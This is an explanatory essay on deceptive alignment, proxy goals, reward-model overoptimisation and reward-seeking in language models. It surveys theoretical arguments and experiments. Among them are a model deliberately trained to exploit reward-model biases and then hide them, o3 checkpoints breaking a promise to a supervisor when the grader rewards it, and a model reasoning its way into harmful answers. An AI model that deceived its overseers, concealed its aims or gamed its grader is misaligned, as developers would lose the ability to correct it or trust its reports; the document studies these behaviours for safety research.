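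Myopia therefore matters more than the content of the proxy. But Treutlein doubts that it provides much safety. A model might be myopic only because it hasn't learned that it will get further opportunities. If it can already plan and has learned a lot about the world, it could become deceptive as soon as it learns this too. A model whose objective covered only its outputs, and not any consequences, would provide a stronger safeguard. It would have to start treating its outputs as causes and also acquire goals about the future before it could become deceptive.

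Deceptive alignment also needs situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of how it fits into the world. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues expect pre-training to reward this only slightly, so a model might go without it for a long time. They expect models to gain it eventually, because knowing how developers select training data helps a model predict that data, and knowing its own workings could help it predict text about or by other AI systems. Jacob Pfau commented on the Alignment Forum version that the benefit of situational awareness should grow as developers filter their data more strictly. Hubinger agreed that it helps in pre-training, but less than in training where a model acts directly in the world.

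### Refining a proxy or adding a second goal

*Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, an essay by the researcher David Wheaton, argues that gradient descent would more easily refine an existing proxy than make a model deceptive. The essay considers a model whose goal is its own flawed representation of the training objective. The model can't pretend to share the training objective, because it doesn't represent any difference between that objective and its goal. When the flaw leads to a bad output, a small change to the goal improves performance immediately. Deception would require a second, more accurate representation of the objective and a reason to act on it, and a small step towards either brings no benefit.

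The argument is weaker if the model's goal was never a representation of the training objective, even an inaccurate one. A model whose goal is to make paperclips can learn exactly what training rewards and still have that goal.

Proxies for prediction could be of either kind. Suppose a model's goal is to output the next token that a careful writer would choose. Each typo in the training text could shift that goal towards the token the actual writer chose, until the goal was simply to predict the next token. Strict grammaticality is more like the goal of making paperclips, because a network can predict precisely how often people make mistakes and still aim only for correct sentences.

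A grammaticality maximiser would also have to care about sentences far in the future before it had any reason to deceive, and Wheaton argues that pre-training doesn't push it to do so. The loss on each token is calculated separately. Suppose the maximiser cares about its next million tokens and training has a trillion left. It gains nothing by waiting for training to end, so caring that far ahead doesn't improve its predictions. Its horizon would have to grow about a millionfold before waiting helped, and no small increase before then would lower the loss. This is a more serious obstacle than the interdependence in the professor example, where strengthening either component slightly increased the value of the other.

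Wheaton applies similar reasoning to situational awareness, arguing that knowing it is in training doesn't help a model predict internet text. That seems too strong, because there are ways such knowledge could improve predictions. The argument about horizons doesn't depend on this claim.

It is less clear how good a model's idea of the objective has to be for refinement to work. The model might form a crude version early, keep that as its goal, and store later improvements as separate facts about what training rewards. It would then be like the model whose goal is paperclips. Wheaton's estimate of less than 1 percent also covers advanced systems that developers train on human feedback after pre-training, so it depends on further assumptions about that stage.

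### An agent inside the predictor

Adam Scherlis's *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* describes a deceptive agent that the predictor itself simulates. In his example, training finds a program that simulates a demon called Azazel, tells Azazel that it is inside a language model, and outputs whatever Azazel chooses. Azazel wants paperclips, so it predicts text accurately to ensure that training keeps the program, then stops once people rely on the model for important decisions.

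Scherlis assumes that training favours simple programs, and that a demon who wants paperclips is simpler to specify than an angel who wants to solve the problem. A commenter objected that a program that just predicts text should be shorter than one that simulates a genius with some other goal who then decides to predict text. This objection is strong because the comparison between the demon and the angel leaves out programs with no inner agent. Another commenter pointed out that gradient descent doesn't draw programs at random and keep those with low loss.

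A defender could reply that the agent needs little beyond what prediction already requires. To predict what people write, a model has to predict how they pursue long-term plans, so it needs some machinery for planning. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest that it might be relatively easy for gradient descent to turn this machinery into an agent that plans toward the model's own goals.

Cohen and Hutter explain why a planning routine is not itself an agent. It takes a goal, a list of available actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. When a model predicts an entrepreneur, it gives the routine the entrepreneur's goal and options and uses the resulting plan to work out what the entrepreneur will probably write, but nothing carries out the plan. To become an agent in its own right, the routine would need a different goal, a description of the model's own outputs as its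 available actions, and control over those outputs. There is no evident reason why pre-training would make these changes, since the routine already does what prediction requires.

Cohen and Hutter also argue against expecting deceptive alignment in systems that imitate humans. A deceptive agent needs to believe that it is part of a program on Earth, that its outputs affect its future parameters, and that they will later affect the world. None of these beliefs helps it with its present task. An agent could do that task perfectly while assuming that its environment ceases to exist after each prediction, or while having no opinion about which part of the world "it" is.

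Their second argument is that training would gradually remove the agent. A deceptive network must contain a component that works out what a human would do. During training, the agent is useful only for passing on this component's answer, and a rule that always passed it on would work just as well. Training should therefore replace the agent with something simpler, or reuse its parameters for better predictions.

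Hubinger and colleagues expected instead that the goal of a fully cooperative agent might "crystallise", because training would have little reason to change it. Both accounts start from the fact that the goal makes no difference to the outputs. Which one is right may depend on whether the network has spare parameters. Crystallisation should be less stable in a network that could use the agent's parameters to lower its loss. The goal might persist in a very large network, although a penalty on parameter size would tend to shrink parameters that brought no benefit. Cohen and Hutter say their argument isn't decisive, because it depends on the network's architecture. The argument becomes more complicated if the agent shares parameters with the component that predicts humans.

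They also make a simpler argument, that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. But this assumes that the system continues to imitate humans accurately after training, which a deceptive agent would stop doing.

### When greater competence exposes the goal

In suboptimality alignment, a model with the wrong goal predicts well because of a mistake or limitation, without intending to deceive. Besides the cleaning robot that thinks it is destroying dirt, Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that can achieve its goal in two ways, only the simpler of which also serves the base objective. It behaves as intended until it discovers the more complicated way.

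Dai's model that minimises the stored loss predicts accurately as a means to that goal, for as long as it knows no better method. It doesn't have to conceal anything or expect training to end, and its behaviour could change as soon as someone gave it a tool for overwriting the stored number.

Getting better at judging grammar could make the grammaticality maximiser worse at prediction. Suppose it can't yet judge which verbs are grammatical, so it copies how often writers use each one. After "The professor will", it gives "teach" a probability of 85 percent and has the lowest possible loss, 0.85 bits. Once it can judge grammar, it no longer needs to copy writers and might give 97 percent to "cook", which is just as grammatical. Its loss would then rise to 6.31 bits.

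If this happened during pre-training, gradient descent could correct the rise in loss by changing the network's goal or by restoring the mistake that had made it a good predictor. Hubinger and colleagues define suboptimality alignment partly as a case where training has selected a system for its useful mistakes. If the network made the discovery after training, there would be no update. Low loss at one level of competence is therefore weak evidence about how the same goal will affect a more competent model.

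### Goals that outlast further training

In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that scaling up pre-training would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) lowered the estimate to 1 to 5 percent, because much larger models still seemed to be predictors rather than agents. This observation supports the view that pre-training rarely produces a coherent agent with goals of its own. It is weaker evidence against a mild proxy, which could persist in a model that nobody would describe as an agent.

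Predictors can also act out goals that they don't have. The researcher Owain Evans guesses, according to a 2026 summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi, that most sophisticated agency in current models operates through personas, the characters that a model plays. The training text influences these characters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems, and found that such text contributes to misalignment. A good predictor that expected an AI character to behave badly would write it that way, even if no proxy objective had survived training.

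Recent evidence on whether more training removes an unwanted goal is not very reassuring, and it comes largely from models that had further training after pre-training. Hubinger reports that some models have behaved well in training for the wrong reasons, and argues that training on outcomes puts no pressure on the goals of such models. The same essay describes progress on methods that reduce the problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) is more pessimistic, reporting that current systems still misbehave despite these methods and training in good character. But it attributes the misbehaviour mainly to drives and heuristics that badly designed rewards have reinforced, rather than to coherent goals. If that is right, further training has failed to remove habits, which is a different problem from an agent that predicts well in order to protect its goal.

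## Training on rewards after pre-training

Most models in use have had further training on human ratings and on tasks that a program can check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. For programming and mathematics tasks, the reward often comes from running tests or checking the answer.

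### A different objective

The base objective is now reward, so training penalises a model for predicting text badly only if that lowers the reward. The claim that a model pursuing a proxy will eventually predict worse than one that aims to predict is therefore no reason to expect this training to remove proxies. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also relied on prediction being simple to describe, and what human raters want is much more complicated.

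Training on rewards after pre-training scores the model's own outputs. A model can score higher by knowing what the grader rewards and what mistakes it makes, so situational awareness may help the model more than it does in pre-training, as Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues warn.

### When a fine-tuned model is still a predictor

A model trained on rewards might remain a predictor. Prompting a model with the start of a cookery book makes it predict how cookery books continue. Training on ratings may work in a similar way, so that the model still predicts text, but only text that meets some condition. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain.

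The best theoretical support involves a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model. Let π₀ be the pre-trained model's distribution over outputs *y*, *r* the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \quad \text{which gives} \quad \pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an output meets the condition, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose a rater thinks a sentence about a professor is 80 percent likely to come from a cookery book if its verb is "cook", and 4 percent likely otherwise. Training would raise "cook" from 5 to 51 percent and lower "teach" from 85 to 44 percent, the same changes a good predictor would make on learning that the sentence came from a cookery book. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to "cook",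 and the model no longer predicts any realistic collection of text.

Real training may not reach this ideal result. Models trained on ratings often show mode collapse, settling on one kind of high-scoring answer and neglecting others that are just as good. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues explain this by the direction of the KL divergence. Pre-training penalises a model for giving low probability to anything people write, while training on ratings penalises it for writing things people wouldn't. If people continue "The professor will" with "teach" 85% of the time, a model that always does so has an infinite excess loss in pre-training, because it gives the other continuations zero probability. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence reduces it to log₂(1/0.85), or 0.23 bits.

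Training on rewards could turn a predictor into an agent in at least two ways. Gradient descent might take the planning machinery that the model uses to predict a helpful person, connect it directly to the model's outputs and discard the rest. Or the rewards might condition the model's predictions in such a complicated way that an agent with a simple goal, which works out at run time what the raters want, has a shorter description than the conditioned predictor. Mixing pre-training text into the later training should help against the first change, because the model would still need its general predictive abilities. Even if the model remains a predictor, the reward may not determine what it predicts, because predicting a very helpful AI and predicting an AI that pretends to be helpful could earn the same ratings.

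### Proxies written into the reward

More training can correct a proxy that the model has learned, but it reinforces a proxy in the reward. Suppose raters want informative answers, and a model has learned to write long ones. If the reward tracks informativeness, further training can penalise padding. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, further training produces more padding. The second case is an outer alignment problem and an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

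Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a language model against a proxy reward. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of pairs of responses, then optimised a language model against these proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

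They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

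The constants α and β differ between the methods, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-*n* and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Beyond that, the optimised model is worse than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

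Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, a response two points above average on the proxy is expected to be one point above average on the true score. Selecting more strongly on the proxy would then raise the true score by less than the proxy score, but would not lower it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was reliable, such as answers so long that extra length no longer indicates quality.

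Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. A penalty on KL divergence only had the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve the gold score available at a given distance. Gao and colleagues also calculate that collecting fresh judgements in *k* rounds would add β*d* log *k* to the final score, if the constants stayed the same in every round. Fresh judgements serve as distinguishing examples here, but they can correct the model only by first changing the reward.

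Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on how much true reward *M* comparisons can support:

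$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

*K* is the KL divergence allowed in training, σ is the spread of true scores among responses, and *p* is the fraction of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes normally distributed scores. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit. More data raises it slowly, from 3.9σ to 5.4σ as *pM* increases from a thousand to a million. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted square-root-of-logarithm growth explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

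### A model trained to exploit its grader

The language models in these experiments had no evident aim of pleasing a reward model. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have that aim, then had four teams try to discover it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and treated the response that exploited more of the biases as the better one.

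This second stage covered 46 biases and left out five that the documents had described. DPO made the model exploit the five omitted biases more often too, but ordinary fine-tuning on high-scoring responses did not. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited various biases and when it processed the documents about them, which suggests a shared mechanism.

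The spread to omitted biases is evidence of something like an objective by Demski's standard for systematic misalignment, although the model may have just learned to do whatever the documents described. A final round of training taught it to hide its behaviour, and it then almost never admitted to the biases under automated questioning. The researchers built this objective on purpose, so the experiment shows that a model can acquire one, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

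### Whether earlier dispositions survive

If later training mostly reuses what a model learned in pre-training, the model's disposition, good or bad, might survive rewards that favour the opposite. Tice and colleagues tested this with questions that describe a situation and offer an AI two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers. A model pre-trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. When about 1 percent of the text was invented documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate was 9 percent. On questions that the documents did not cover, it fell from 40 to 6 percent.

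Tice and colleagues then gave all their models the same fine-tuning and DPO, including safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model had a rate of 34 percent and the model with the good examples had a rate of 9 percent. The gap had shrunk from 36 to 25 percentage points. Bad examples raised the rate to 51 percent at first, but after the same later training, the model with the bad examples did better than the ordinary one.

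OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used some of the same documents and found a much smaller effect. The researchers added the documents during midtraining, a stage between pre-training and later training, and then applied reinforcement learning.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Invented documents | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout training on text | About 340 million tokens in midtraining |
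| Later training | Fine-tuning and DPO, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety examples |
| Tests | Questions with two options | The same questions, conversations and tasks for agents |

On the two-option questions, OpenAI's models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In conversations, models given good examples and models given bad ones mostly behaved alike. On agent tasks, neither group differed clearly on average from a model given no documents. The smaller number of tokens probably doesn't fully explain these weaker effects, because Tice and colleagues got most of their effect with only 500 million tokens of documents at the end of training on text. The two studies agree where their tests overlap, and OpenAI's results suggest that what the models learned from the documents did not carry over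 to situations unlike those in the documents.

The documents a model reads before fine-tuning matter most when later training is consistent with more than one motive. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that identical fine-tuning can lead to different values depending on these documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed that this influence disappears easily. Their models chose ships for trading runs, either by following a charter or by maximising profit. After midtraining on 190 million tokens about the charter and fine-tuning on 8,192 examples that fitted both motives, a model followed the charter in 90 percent of the test cases that distinguished them. When 164 of the examples favoured profit instead, it followed the charter in 13 percent.

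That is 2 percent of the examples, the same as the share of random levels that changed the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Unlike the distinguishing examples in CoinRun, which favoured the intended goal, these overrode it. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so its statements did not reliably indicate what it would choose.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that forbids harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the model answered 60 percent of such requests harmfully, compared with 82 percent for a version without the constitution. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. By then, the model reasoned that its rules didn't apply before giving 92 percent of its harmful answers, compared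 with 34 percent for the other version. Some dispositions lasted longer, as models with a constitution still cheated less on short written tasks after training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks.

### Reward-seeking and longer training

A model might also learn to pursue the grader's approval itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A strongly reward-seeking model resembles Wei Dai's example of a model that minimises the stored loss, and in training it can behave exactly like a model that cares about the intended task.

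Højmark and colleagues separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants by changing what models believed about each. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and the leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

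They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader would reward finishing the task, and 24 percent if the grader would reward honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The tendency to side with the grader on coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, also rose on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the evidence was mixed on some of them. Behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This is good evidence that longer training strengthened reward-seeking in that run, but it doesn't show whether the model valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

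Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that reasoning about graders increased in the same run. Bad behaviour did not always increase with it. In one test, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began, and successful cheating in the training tasks remained very rare. Later alignment training had uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released model, the share of responses containing reasoning about graders fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent in a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent in one with an impossible programming task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large drop occurred because the model's motives improved or because it stopped writing the reasoning down.

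Longer training doesn't always increase or eliminate cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that doubling training from 400 to 800 steps on an easy set of programming tasks left the rate of cheating almost unchanged.

The usual way to correct a proxy objective is to add training examples on which it fails. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader gets full reward on the new examples too. When the grader's judgement differs from what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader gets more reward than one that does what they intended. Training on such examples strengthens reward-seeking unless the developers first correct the grader.
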